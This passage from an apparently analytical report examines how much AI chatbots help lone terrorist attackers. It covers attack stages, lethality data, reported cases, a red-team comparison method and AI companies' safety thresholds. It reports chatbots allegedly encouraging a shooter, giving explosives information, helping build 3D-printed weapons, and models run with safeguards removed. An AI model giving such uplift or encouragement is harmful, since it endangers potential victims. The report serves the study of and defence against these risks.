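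His clearest example compares two attacks in Britain. The medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 lacked the bomb-making skill of the petty criminals who had bombed London's transport system two years earlier. The doctors had far more formal education, but it helped them little in making bombs. Two of the 2005 bombers had also trained in Pakistan.

Practical skill also depends on local experience. Two of the September 11 hijackers had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia and were meant to be pilots, but they struggled to rent a flat in California, learn English and complete flight training. Men who had lived in Germany for years replaced them as pilots. The conspirators behind the 2004 Madrid train bombings drew on years of living in Spain and, in some cases, experience of drug trafficking. A person with no criminal past who plans an attack alone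 has to acquire such skills without help or manage without them.

Practising builds practical skill, but it is also the activity that neighbours and police are most likely to notice. Kenney found that some training camps let students fire weapons or set off explosives only on the last day, which protected the camp but left the students unskilled. Lack of practice leads to mistakes, which can also attract attention.

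In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Kenney uses the distinction to challenge the common view that the internet is a reliable source of operational knowledge for terrorists. The American magazine Reason reports that the researcher Benson similarly argues that written designs are no substitute for experience of making weapons.

Kenney's argument has two limits when applied to lone actors. First, it explains failed bombings much better than shootings, which require little technical knowledge and for which many attackers already own the weapon. Second, he studied people in networks, so his evidence shows how hard these skills were to acquire even with comrades and teachers. They are probably harder to acquire alone, but he did not test that. Jensen and colleagues found no significant link between training for a plot and succeeding in it. This doesn't refute Kenney, because their measure includes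 training of any kind and quality, and on his account training brings a risk of exposure as well as skill.

Kenney was writing about manuals and websites. Unlike them, an AI assistant can answer questions and correct mistakes, so it could supply some of what he counted as practical skill, but the attacker would still have to practise.

### Lethality and the capable few

*Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) combined the sociologist Ramón Spaaij's cases of lone attacks with a database of attacks by groups in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. The average group attack killed almost one person, and the average lone attack about half as many. The figures usually cited show a wider gap, with 0.62 deaths per lone attack and about 1.60 per group attack. They also come from Spaaij's data, but according to War on the Rocks, a national security website, 1.60 is the average for all terrorist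 attacks in the countries he studied, including those by lone actors.

In the United States, however, Phillips found that lone attackers were generally more lethal than groups. Schuurman and colleagues suggest that easier access to firearms may be the reason. Phillips's main explanation, in *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* (2016) on the politics blog The Monkey Cage, is that strong American counterterrorism makes it hard for groups to organise an attack. He mentions access to high-capacity weapons only as one possible reason why American lone attackers kill more people than lone attackers elsewhere. Both explanations might therefore hold, with firearms raising the number of deaths from lone attacks and counterterrorism lowering the number from group attacks.

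Averages over all attacks also mix people who wanted to kill with people who did not. Most terrorist attacks kill nobody, and Turner and colleagues point out that some movements deliberately avoid casualties. A group that damages empty buildings lowers the average for groups, but its attacks don't show what groups can do when they mean to kill. Turner and colleagues' *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe* (2021) reports that American lone actors commit more severe attacks than other terrorists, especially when injuries are counted along with deaths.

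A handful of people cause much of the harm. Only 24 of the 72 European attacks killed anyone. The man who attacked Oslo and the island of Utøya in 2011 killed 77 people, or 39 percent of all the deaths in the database. He and two others, one who killed seven people in Toulouse and Montauban in 2012 and one who killed ten, caused 48 percent of the deaths.

A single attack as deadly as the one in Norway can change a study's conclusion. Hudson (2016), in *Extremist lone-wolf killers pose 'more serious threat' than Islamists, study claims*, reported that far-right lone attackers in Europe had killed 94 people and Islamist ones 16. Without the Norwegian attack, the far-right total is 17. Excluding that attack also strengthens the apparent link between military training and deaths. People with some military training made up 19 percent of the European perpetrators and caused 29 percent of the deaths,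 a difference Palombi and Gomis considered too small to support a firm conclusion. The Norwegian attacker had no such training, and without his victims, the trained minority caused nearly half of the remaining deaths, although a few severe attacks could account for that figure too.

Palombi and Gomis describe the Norwegian attacker as organised, disciplined and patient, unlike most people in the database. Schuurman and colleagues add that he understood the need for secrecy, and argue that the popular image of the lone attacker was "built from exceptions" like him. They conclude that most lone actors are detectable but that the most dangerous may be the hardest to find. He still made mistakes, including a failed trip abroad to buy weapons, and Palombi and Gomis list several other things he did that could have exposed him. He succeeded partly because nobody put the signs together.

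Technical help would probably make the most difference to someone who has the patience and discipline to see a plan through but lacks the skill. Such people fall between the typical lone attacker, who kills nobody, and the most capable, who have already shown that they can manage without an AI company's product. A company that planned only for one of those two extremes would overlook the people in between. These studies can't show how many of them there are.

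## Which obstacles AI assistance would lower

A lack of information, skill, materials or nerve can stop a lone attacker's plan, and so can other people who notice something, intervene or refuse to help. A chatbot can supply information and teach part of a skill. It can also strengthen or weaken the attacker's nerve, since he can talk to it about the attack for months. It can't supply a weapon or keep a neighbour from calling the police.

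An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can do somewhat more. Besides explaining things to the user, it can save him work by searching many websites, writing messages and placing orders. The table gives the main obstacle at each stage and the likely effect of each kind of system. The entries are judgements based mostly on case histories from before chatbots, and nobody has measured the effects.

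| Stage | Main obstacle | What a chatbot could change | What an agent could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying motivated | Nerve; other people's approval | Possibly a lot, in either direction | Little |
| Choosing a plan | Information; judgement | Some, by comparing options quickly | Faster research |
| Obtaining a weapon | Materials; sellers and legal checks | Little | Some searching and ordering, which leaves records |
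| Making it work | Skill, if the weapon is complex | Some for a complex weapon, little for a simple one | Little without physical equipment |
| Avoiding notice | Discipline; other people | Mixed: fewer human helpers, but a record of the conversation | Mixed: fewer human contacts, but more records |
| Carrying it out | Nerve; skill under stress; police and bystanders | Little | Little, unless it controls a machine |

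### The six stages

A chatbot's effect is hardest to predict at the motivation stage. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how chatbots could answer a person's questions, validate his grievances, reduce his uncertainty and keep him committed over long periods. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a 2026 study of the Islamic State's use of technology, expect chatbots to take over some of the work of its "virtual planners", members who used the internet to coach supporters through attacks. The comparison is limited because virtual planners wanted the attacks to happen, while the developers of most commercial chatbots try to train them to refuse such help.

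Choosing a plan takes information and judgement. Schuurman and colleagues confirmed that 36 percent of their 55 lone actors considered more than one target and that 38 percent went to look at a target in person. They had no information on about a third of cases for each question. A chatbot could shorten the research, but this helps little if research wasn't the obstacle, and for a simple attack it probably seldom was. An accurate assessment from a chatbot could also persuade someone that his plan won't work, and he might then give up or settle for a simpler one.

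Obtaining a weapon depends mostly on what a person already owns, what the law allows and who will sell to him. Money seems to have been a minor obstacle, since only 13 percent of the 55 took steps to raise extra funds, though the researchers had no information on another 29 percent. Conversation with an AI model doesn't change any of these conditions. An AI agent could do some of the searching and ordering, but sellers who have to check a buyer's identity will still do so, and every order creates a record.

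Technical advice matters most for making the weapon work, at least when the weapon is complex. In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, Gill, Corner and colleagues studied 223 terrorists whom British courts had convicted or who had died carrying out attacks in the United Kingdom between 1990 and 2014. Among those who plotted an attack, the odds of having learned something online were 3.34 times as high for people who planned to use explosives as for those who did not, and 4.5 times as high for people who chose government targets as for those who chose civilians. People who planned unarmed assaults were less likely than others to have learned online. Attackers therefore seem to look for technical help mainly when the plan is difficult.

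Kenney argued that manuals don't give their readers skill, and the same is true of a chatbot's advice. Broekaert and Clarke report that the Islamic State, which had far more resources than any lone actor, made worse vehicle bombs towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers who knew how to build them had died. A chatbot could replace some of what such people know, but it can correct only the mistakes that the user notices and describes, and a novice may not know what to report.

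The case histories suggest that avoiding notice depends mostly on discipline rather than information. Only 24 percent of the 55 lone actors tried to hide weapons or materials, and only 6 percent took any steps to protect their data. Most kept incriminating things at home. People who skip such obvious precautions are unlikely to have failed for lack of advice, and a chatbot that only answers questions won't help them unless they ask about precautions.

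A chatbot might affect secrecy more by replacing human helpers. Some lone actors had help with preparation, and anyone who helps, even unwittingly, could later tell the police. Someone who asks a chatbot instead avoids creating that potential witness. But if a company runs the chatbot, the conversation is on its servers and the company may read it. When people download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, the developer has no such record. Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters discussing this advantage in their chat rooms.

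During the attack itself, a person faces stress, bad luck and other people's reactions. CSIS argues that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor preparation or bad logistics, and that AI cannot remove these constraints. Machines that act physically could eventually change this. Broekaert and Clarke expect some Islamic State branches to adapt AI-assisted navigation for commercial drones, but they found no clear evidence that the group had used fully autonomous weapons. A lone actor would have fewer people to help him build such a weapon.

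### The objection that it is already on the internet

A common objection to worrying about AI assistance is that anyone motivated enough could find the same information with a search engine. Terrorists have used the internet for decades, so there is some evidence on how much easy access to information helps them.

Gill and colleagues found that 54 percent of their sample had learned about some aspect of their intended activity online, and that the figure had risen to 76 percent since 2012. About a third used online material to prepare for an attack, but only one in ten used it to overcome a particular obstacle in planning one. The one-in-ten figure is probably too low, because the study relied on public sources and counted missing information as a "no". Only half of the convictions concerned a planned attack, so the share among people who planned one could be as high as 20 percent. Even so,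 most of the online learning the researchers could document did not help anyone past an obstacle that had stopped them.

The failed car bombings in London and Glasgow are one cited example of attackers overcoming a hurdle online. The attackers found instructions there but failed at the next obstacle.

The internet seems to have partly substituted for accomplices. In the same data, the odds of having learned online were 2.64 times as high for lone actors as for cell members, and the ratio was 5 for lone actors who had tried and failed to recruit others. (The paper also lists cell members among those more likely to learn online, which contradicts the first figure, but its discussion is consistent with the figure.) Two of the researchers had earlier found that lone actors had come to rely more on the internet for learning and contact, but that the internet had not caused their number to grow.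 If AI follows the same pattern, it will affect how attackers learn more than it affects their number.

Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, in *Identifying distinct types of internet use that predict the likelihood of planning*, or committing an attack, used better sources. They analysed professional risk assessments of 377 people convicted of terrorism-related offences in England and Wales, all of whom had used the internet in connection with their radicalisation or plans. They divided them by what they did online:

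| Main use of the internet | People | Had planned or committed an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up tactical information | 33 | 86% |
| Only read about ideology or terrorist groups | 67 | 30% |
| Posted propaganda or talked to fellow believers | 275 | 21% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how committed the assessors judged them to be, or in how ready they were to use violence. The plotters therefore differed more in what they looked up than in how strongly they held their beliefs. This doesn't show that the information made the attacks possible, because someone who has already decided on an attack has a reason to look up tactics. His searches may also be part of the evidence that convicted him of planning it. The groups also overlap, since 48 people in the last row had looked up tactical information too.

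The objection is strongest when a person needs a simple fact found on a single web page. It is weaker when he doesn't know what to search for, can't tell a good source from a bad one, or has made a mistake he doesn't understand. A chatbot can help him work through these problems, which a search engine leaves him to solve alone. A chatbot's wrong answers may also hinder him, but less so as models improve.

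Even a fair comparison between novices with a chatbot and novices with only a search engine would miss the effect of months of replies that take the project seriously, which matters for lone actors. A library or search engine provides information without that kind of company.

### A simple model of success

Suppose that an attack succeeds only if the person gets through five stages, and that his chance at each is independent of the others. His overall chance is then the product:

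$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Help at one stage can multiply $P$ by at most $1/p$, because perfect help raises that stage's chance of success from $p$ to 1. The table below uses invented numbers to compare a complex plan with one that uses a simple weapon. Obtaining a weapon and making it work count as a single stage.

| Stage | Chance, complex plan | Largest possible gain | Chance, simple weapon | Largest possible gain |
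|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying motivated | 0.3 | ×3.3 | 0.3 | ×3.3 |
| Choosing a workable plan | 0.5 | ×2 | 0.5 | ×2 |
| Getting a working weapon | 0.2 | ×5 | 0.9 | ×1.1 |
| Avoiding notice | 0.5 | ×2 | 0.5 | ×2 |
| Carrying it out | 0.6 | ×1.7 | 0.6 | ×1.7 |
| Whole attack | 0.9% | | 4.05% | |

For the complex plan, doubling the chance of getting a working weapon from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the chance of success from 0.9 to 1.8 percent. With the simple weapon, even perfect technical help raises the chance of success only from 4.05 to 4.5 percent, an increase of one ninth. Simple attacks therefore gain little from technical help. They could gain most from stronger motivation, which a chatbot would affect by encouraging the attacker.

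Technical help can also change which plan a person chooses. Suppose a chatbot makes the complex plan look feasible to someone who would otherwise have used a simple weapon, and he switches. Even if the chatbot doubles his chance of getting a working weapon, his chance of success falls from 4.05 percent with the simple plan to 1.8 percent with the complex one. The expected harm still rises if the complex attack would do more than 2.25 times as much damage, and it more than doubles if the attack would do five times as much.

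Whether complex attacks do much more damage than simple ones depends on the weapon. In the European database of lone attacks, bombs killed far fewer people than guns, so a switch from guns to bombs would probably have saved lives. A switch to a more complex attack is most worrying when a successful one could kill far more people than a shooting.

An attacker who gets technical help from a monitored service may expose his plot. If using the service halves his chance of avoiding notice, from 0.5 to 0.25, the complex plan's chance of success falls back to 0.9 percent, the same as without help. With the simple weapon, a drop from 0.5 to 0.45 is enough to cancel out perfect technical help. Both results assume that someone sees the warning in the conversation and acts on it in time.

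### Where the model fails

The model's main weakness is that its stages are not independent. Believing that an attack is feasible helps a person stay motivated, so a convincing answer to a technical question could raise the chance of passing the motivation stage as well as the weapon stage, even if the answer is wrong. Repeated failures could lower both chances.

Encouragement may also affect several stages at once, because a person who feels sure of himself might practise more, recover from setbacks and keep his nerve on the day. If encouragement raised the chance of success at each of the complex plan's five stages by 15 percent of its value, the overall chance would about double, as it would if the chance at the weapon stage alone doubled. With the simple weapon, the chance at the weapon stage can rise by only a ninth, but the overall chance would still almost double, from 4.05 to about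 7.9 percent. Discouragement that lowered the chance at every stage by 15 percent would cut the overall chance by more than half.

People also differ in ability, so calculating with averages would underestimate the danger and make it look more evenly spread than it is. In a plan with two stages, each with an average success rate of 0.5, 25 percent of people succeed if everyone has that chance at both stages. If half of them have a chance of 0.9 at both stages and the other half 0.1, 41 percent succeed, almost all of them from the more capable half.

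The model also treats each stage as a single attempt, but people can try again or change their plans. A person with a 0.2 chance of getting a weapon to work has about a 0.49 chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. More attempts usually take more time, and time increases the risk of discovery. For example, if he has a 0.9 chance of going unnoticed in any given month, he has a 0.53 chance over six months but 0.73 over three. Assistance that only sped up his preparations would improve his odds, even if it taught him nothing he couldn't have learned elsewhere.

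Finally, the model covers only the rate at which attempts succeed. Chatbots could also change how many people make an attempt.

### Efficiency or transformation

Terrorism researchers disagree about how much AI assistance would help attackers. Sceptics argue that it makes some of a terrorist's tasks more efficient without transforming what he can do. They start from the concept of an affordance, which is what a technology actually lets a particular user do. This can differ greatly from what the technology's features suggest. A user may even believe a tool will help when it doesn't, which is called a false affordance.

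On this view, terrorists mostly need tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to use. CSIS reports that guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Terrorists have often been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to livestreaming, but much slower to adopt new ways of attacking. After 2001, governments worried about terrorists using weapons of mass destruction and then cyberweapons, while many attackers turned to knives and vehicles. A chatbot that finds and summarises public information speeds up what a search engine already did. Radicalisation also depends heavily on personal relationships, and nobody has yet shown that a machine can automate it.

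The sceptics add that exaggerating the threat diverts money and attention from countering the methods attackers actually use, and that public alarm can push governments into bad decisions.

Their critics accept most of this description but draw a different conclusion. They argue that AI is more likely to affect someone radicalising alone gradually than through the one decisive piece of information the sceptics look for, which would turn an incapable person into a capable one. Over a long exchange, a chatbot could settle a doubt, correct a misunderstanding, help him justify his choice of victim and keep treating the plan as worth discussing. A tester who graded each reply separately would not see serious uplift in any of them. The critics also point out that an open-weight model with its safeguards removed is cheap, adaptable and easy to use, and that no company can monitor or withdraw it.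 If terrorists' conservatism leads them to prefer technology of this kind, it is a reason to expect them to adopt such models.

Broekaert and Clarke take a position between the two. They conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the likely ones only moderately so, and that small gains in efficiency can still add up to large effects over time. They describe terrorists adopting a technology in phases, starting with clumsy experiments and becoming effective once both the technology and the tactics have improved. They quote the terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he once dismissed the risk from drones because he pictured terrorists copying American military aircraft. The Islamic State instead adapted small commercial drones. A lack of effective use in the early years is therefore weak evidence that later use will be ineffective too.

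The two sides mostly agree about the size of each gain but disagree about how many stages the gains affect and whether they multiply. The sceptics have the better evidence on obtaining a weapon and carrying out the attack, where materials and nerve matter more than information. The critics' case is most plausible for motivation, but it rests on an effect that nobody has measured in people planning violence, and it requires a model that encourages them. CSIS expects a modest increase in the competence of low-level attackers, and points out that even small improvements matter where lone actors are already a serious risk.

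This disagreement affects what a developer should try to prevent. If the sceptics are right, the priority is to refuse technical help with the few complex plans that could do exceptional harm, since refusing it for simple attacks changes little. If their critics are right, the developer also needs to keep the model from making a simple attack seem reasonable, since that could help someone commit one even if the model refused every technical question.

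## Attacks and plots in which AI was used

Good records of how attackers used AI would help determine how much it assists them. Some records now exist, but most are a sentence or two from a police officer or prosecutor, and few of the attackers' conversations with AI are public.

### Counting the cases

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, keeps the most widely quoted count of these attacks and plots. Its July 2026 press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, reports more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The Czech news site Novinky.cz still gave the same figures in November.

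The tracker covers terrorism, extremist violence and mass violence, and counts a case only if AI served as an "operational assistant", which should exclude people who used AI only to make propaganda. But the organisation's evidence isn't limited to lone actors. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes the organisation's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT for research before a deadly bombing in Delhi in November 2025.

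In a count like this, a death is linked to AI if the attacker used AI while preparing the attack, even if the attack would have happened anyway. If each attack had a 95 percent chance of happening without AI and killing the same number of people, AI would account for about 3.5 of the 70 deaths, on average. If the chance were 50 percent, it would account for 35. Nobody knows the right percentage, and it surely differs from case to case.

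The total also depends on what counts as using AI. The man who drove into a crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, killing 14 people, had scouted the area wearing Meta smart glasses (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026, *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*). Whether to count those deaths, which equal a fifth of 70, depends on whether the glasses are defined as an AI tool.

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), a narrower count from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. In 2025, Zoschak and Keneally found 74 attacks and disrupted plots in the United States, and Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) recorded 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union, including foiled and failed ones. Together these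 make 119 cases, so known AI use probably appears in fewer than a tenth of cases. The comparison is rough because the three sources use different definitions and cover different areas. Zoschak and Keneally also coded each incident's weapons, targets and motives but not AI use, so some of their 74 cases may involve AI that nobody has reported.

The number of cases will almost certainly grow, but that alone won't show that AI is making violence more common. As more people use chatbots for everyday tasks, more attackers will have used them too, just as nearly all attackers now have a phone.

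### Five cases

**Las Vegas, January 2025.** A 37-year-old US Army special forces soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel just before it exploded. The explosion injured seven bystanders, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. His writings indicated that he had not meant to kill anyone else, Catalini (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

Police found at least 17 questions about explosives and firearms in his ChatGPT history, including where to get supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*. He asked them all within a single hour on 27 December, the day before he rented the vehicle, when he was reportedly considering a different location. He therefore used the chatbot while he was still choosing a plan and gathering materials.

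The Las Vegas sheriff said the Cybertruck bombing was the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. According to SAN's *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan attack*, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given the bomber information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. OpenAI's account is plausible, even though the company has an interest in giving it, because the bomber had years of military training and spent only an hour asking questions. He could probably have done the same research with a search engine in an evening.

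The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* argues that the main danger is the time AI saves, because slow planning gave attackers time to reconsider and the authorities time to find them. This worry is reasonable for a plan that needs months of research, but it hardly applies to this plot. If a plotter has a 10 percent chance of being discovered each month, finishing a day earlier lowers his risk by only about a third of a percentage point.

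The sheriff said that the man had no criminal history and that neither the local police nor the FBI had been aware of him as a threat. The sheriff also knew of no government system that could have flagged the questions. OpenAI could have noticed them and would have had five days to act.

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Public information about his use of AI is limited and disputed. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, and OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

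If the allegation is correct, the chatbot influenced his motivation. He didn't need its help to get a weapon, since according to the county sheriff the gun had been the service weapon of his stepmother, a deputy. Whether he would have gone ahead without the conversations is much harder to judge, because it depends on how settled his intention was when they began, and that might not be clear even from a complete log.

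**Palm Springs, May 2025.** A man bombed a fertility clinic in California and died in the explosion. Zoschak and Keneally classify his motive as anti-natalist, meaning that he thought it wrong to bring children into the world. Federal prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Technical advice should matter most in this kind of plan, but prosecutors also charged a second man with supplying him with materials, so he allegedly had an accomplice for the step that a chatbot can't do.

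**Pirkkala, May 2025.** A 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Finland. He had used generative AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack, according to GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology. In the manifesto he wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and he gave no political motive (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*).

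A stabbing takes little technical knowledge, so he could probably have carried it out without AI. He could also have written a manifesto without it, though perhaps a worse one. Help with writing may matter more than it seems in a case like this, because he apparently wanted an audience. He recorded the attack on Snapchat and asked on social media for someone to save the video until his release. He also allegedly shared the manifesto in WhatsApp groups. If he did that before the attack, other people had a chance to raise the alarm, regardless of what the AI company could see.

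**Acton, August 2026.** Prosecutors in Massachusetts have charged a teenager with murdering his mother and younger brother. They say he had used ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). He has not been convicted, and no court has tested the claim.

Even if it is true, the stories might have been a rehearsal, strengthened a wish he already had, or had no effect. Many people write violent fiction and hurt nobody. He could also have made up such stories himself, although a chatbot would have produced them quickly and in whatever detail it allowed.

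### What they used it for

The table summarises the five cases. The last column gives a judgement of what would have happened without AI, and most of these judgements are uncertain.

| Case | Reported use of AI | Source of the claim | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Looking up materials and rules | Police review of his chat history | Probably much the same attack |
| Florida State | Encouragement | Lawsuit; OpenAI denies liability | Unclear; he had access to a gun |
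| Palm Springs | Looking up explosives | Federal prosecutors | Unclear; an alleged accomplice supplied materials |
| Pirkkala | Writing a manifesto; preparing | GNET | Probably the same attack |
| Acton | Violent stories about his family | Prosecutors; untested in court | Unclear |

In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) found three recurring uses of AI in their database of that year's plots and attacks. People used AI to learn, to visualise the planned attack, for example by creating images of it, and to refine their tactics through personalised conversation. The first use, looking things up, is the most familiar and resembles what terrorists were already doing online before chatbots.

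A search engine is a close substitute for AI when someone wants to learn, but it can't draw the attack he has in mind or write a story about his own family. Making a plan vivid might help someone hold on to it for months, or it might satisfy him without violence. Nobody has tested which is more common among people planning an attack.

Official accounts less often describe suspects talking to a chatbot about their feelings, though such talk was central to the Windsor Castle case. It may be more common than these accounts suggest, because police and prosecutors usually describe a suspect's chat history to show that he planned the crime, and a question about explosives does that better than months of complaints about loneliness. A journalist who obtains the full logs may find a different emphasis. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reports that *Mother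 Jones* found months of conversation about mass violence in the case of the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### Whether AI has ever been decisive

A contribution is decisive if the attack would not have happened without it, or would have done much less harm. The public evidence doesn't establish this for any of the five cases.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is one of the closest candidates for a case in which AI help was decisive. *ChatGPT Helped "Sadistic" School Shooter Build 3D-Printed Weapons* (Armed with Reason, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a later *Mother Jones* investigation, reports that ChatGPT helped the attacker make weapons. Whether that help was decisive also depends on whether the attacker used those weapons in the shooting and whether other guns were available.

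The Delhi bombing is another candidate, since the accused man allegedly used ChatGPT to learn about making a device. But CSIS points out that the charge sheet also names YouTube. If either source would have been enough, ChatGPT was not decisive. In a third case, New York police arrested a man in June 2025 for throwing a home-made device onto subway tracks, and he claimed that he had "used AI" to help make it. His claim doesn't establish how much of the work the AI did. GNET concludes that the specific effect of generative AI is hard to determine in the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases.

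*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes how Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs, compares chatbots with search engines. Testers take a question, use software to run the equivalent web searches, collect what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, and grade the difference between that and the chatbot's response. In a pilot with 27 models, around a third of nearly 2,500 responses gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would return.

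The testers wrote the pilot's questions themselves, so it measures what models were willing to provide and does not show that a real attacker received such help. But investigators could apply the same comparison to the answers in a seized log. In the Las Vegas case, for example, this would test OpenAI's statement that the information was already public.

This method has two weaknesses. A competent searcher may find things the attacker would have missed, which would make the chatbot's help look smaller than it was. Grading answers one at a time also misses any encouragement the chatbot gave. To judge that, an investigator would need to compare the attacker's statements before and after he started using the chatbot, along with what he was telling other people. Even then, the investigator would be guessing about his state of mind.

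No case has been proven in which AI was decisive. This fits the sceptics' view that AI mostly makes attackers more efficient, but it is weak evidence against their critics, who expect many small effects. It is also weak evidence about rare and complex plots, since firearms featured in 69 percent of the incidents that Zoschak and Keneally recorded in 2025.

### Which cases come to light

Almost every known case became public after police seized the phone or computer of someone who had attacked or was about to, and an official mentioned what was on it. Varga (2026) argues in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* that in nearly all of a growing cluster of incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI involvement was invisible to the usual counterterrorism methods, including social media monitoring, human informants and threat assessment. If he is right, most cases in which the police never examined a device are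 missing from the counts.

Several other kinds of use leave little public record. A person who runs a model on his own computer creates no record at an AI company, and he may delete the one on his computer. Police may read a chat history and decide not to publish it. If a chatbot refused to help a suspect, he may have turned to another source, and the refusal is then unlikely to make the news.

Which cases are counted also depends on where people look and what they ask. The editor of the AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported harms involving AI, intensively searched Balkan and other southeastern European news sources for incidents the database had missed. When researchers on a Cambridge University project cited by ICCT asked Boko Haram militants about chatbots, the militants said they used them "a lot".

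This suggests that the counts are too low. But news coverage exaggerates how much AI mattered in the cases that surface, because a chatbot's involvement makes an ordinary plot newsworthy. When police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, they announced that he had allegedly used AI in the planning. Any other sources of information he may have used received less attention. Two months later, ICCT noted that the details of the case were still concealed.

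The most serious gap in a count of AI-linked attacks is that it omits people whom a chatbot talked out of an attack. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who discuss violence with a chatbot, 20 would have carried out an attack if chatbots did not exist. The chatbot dissuades eight of them and encourages three others who would otherwise have done nothing, so 15 people attack. If police find a chat history in every case, a tracker would record 15 attacks linked to AI, even though the chatbot reduced the number by five. The tracker would also record 15 if only ten people would have attacked without the chatbot, and it encouraged five more and dissuaded nobody. A count of attacks therefore can't show whether chatbots prevent more violence than they cause.

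The Windsor Castle case is a rare exception. The effect of the chatbot's discouragement is on record only because the man had already reached the castle with a crossbow when he gave himself up. Someone who changed his mind at home would have no reason to tell the police.

The record is also out of date. Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. Four of the five cases above date from the first half of 2025. Models have become far more capable since then, and developers have changed how they respond to violent users, so a similar person could get more or less help from a chatbot today than these cases suggest.

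AI companies hold much of the missing information. They could count the users who described a plan for violence, and record how the model replied and whether those users raised the subject again. They usually can't tell what a user did afterwards, so they would need to work with police or outside researchers. Even then, a user who stopped writing about an attack might have given up the plan, moved to another service or never intended to carry it out.

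## Lone attackers and mass-casualty weapons

Nearly all the attackers described so far used, or planned to use, guns, knives, vehicles or home-made bombs. AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a company tests for and how it will respond, concentrate instead on someone with modest training who uses a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person could do far more harm than an ordinary lone attacker, but there are very few past examples of anyone similar.

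### How the frameworks describe the novice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards once a model can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to a "novice", defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, describes these people by their resources instead of their training, as "low to medium resourced actors".

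| Framework | Who gets the help | What the help leads to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Individuals or groups with basic technical training | A weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | The threshold names no baseline |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Anyone with basic relevant training | A known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google, April 2026 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

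None of these definitions requires the person to be alone. They also describe someone better prepared than the "novice actor" in the safety case discussed at the start, who had little or no experience in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI would count a science graduate who has never worked with dangerous material as a novice, but many of the lone attackers in the case studies probably lacked even that much training.

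Anthropic and OpenAI set separate thresholds for more capable users. Anthropic's concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. It covers models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In April 2026, Google instead added a lower level for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", which is closer to what a lone actor might manage.

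The baseline affects what the test measures. Because OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, a new model can cross the threshold even if a rival's model already gives the same help. This comparison is useful for judging what AI as a whole has changed, but it is little help in judging the effect of one more release. Google lets its assessors consider what other public models can do.

A company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold without having seen a novice succeed. OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT agent*, the safety document for the product of that name, that it was applying its safeguards for high biological and chemical capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

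OpenAI's wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, though the reason was a model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, still repeats the 2025 definition of a novice.

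All three companies define the novice by what he knows or can afford. Their thresholds leave out whether he wants to kill thousands of people, how long he would keep trying, and who might notice.

### The record

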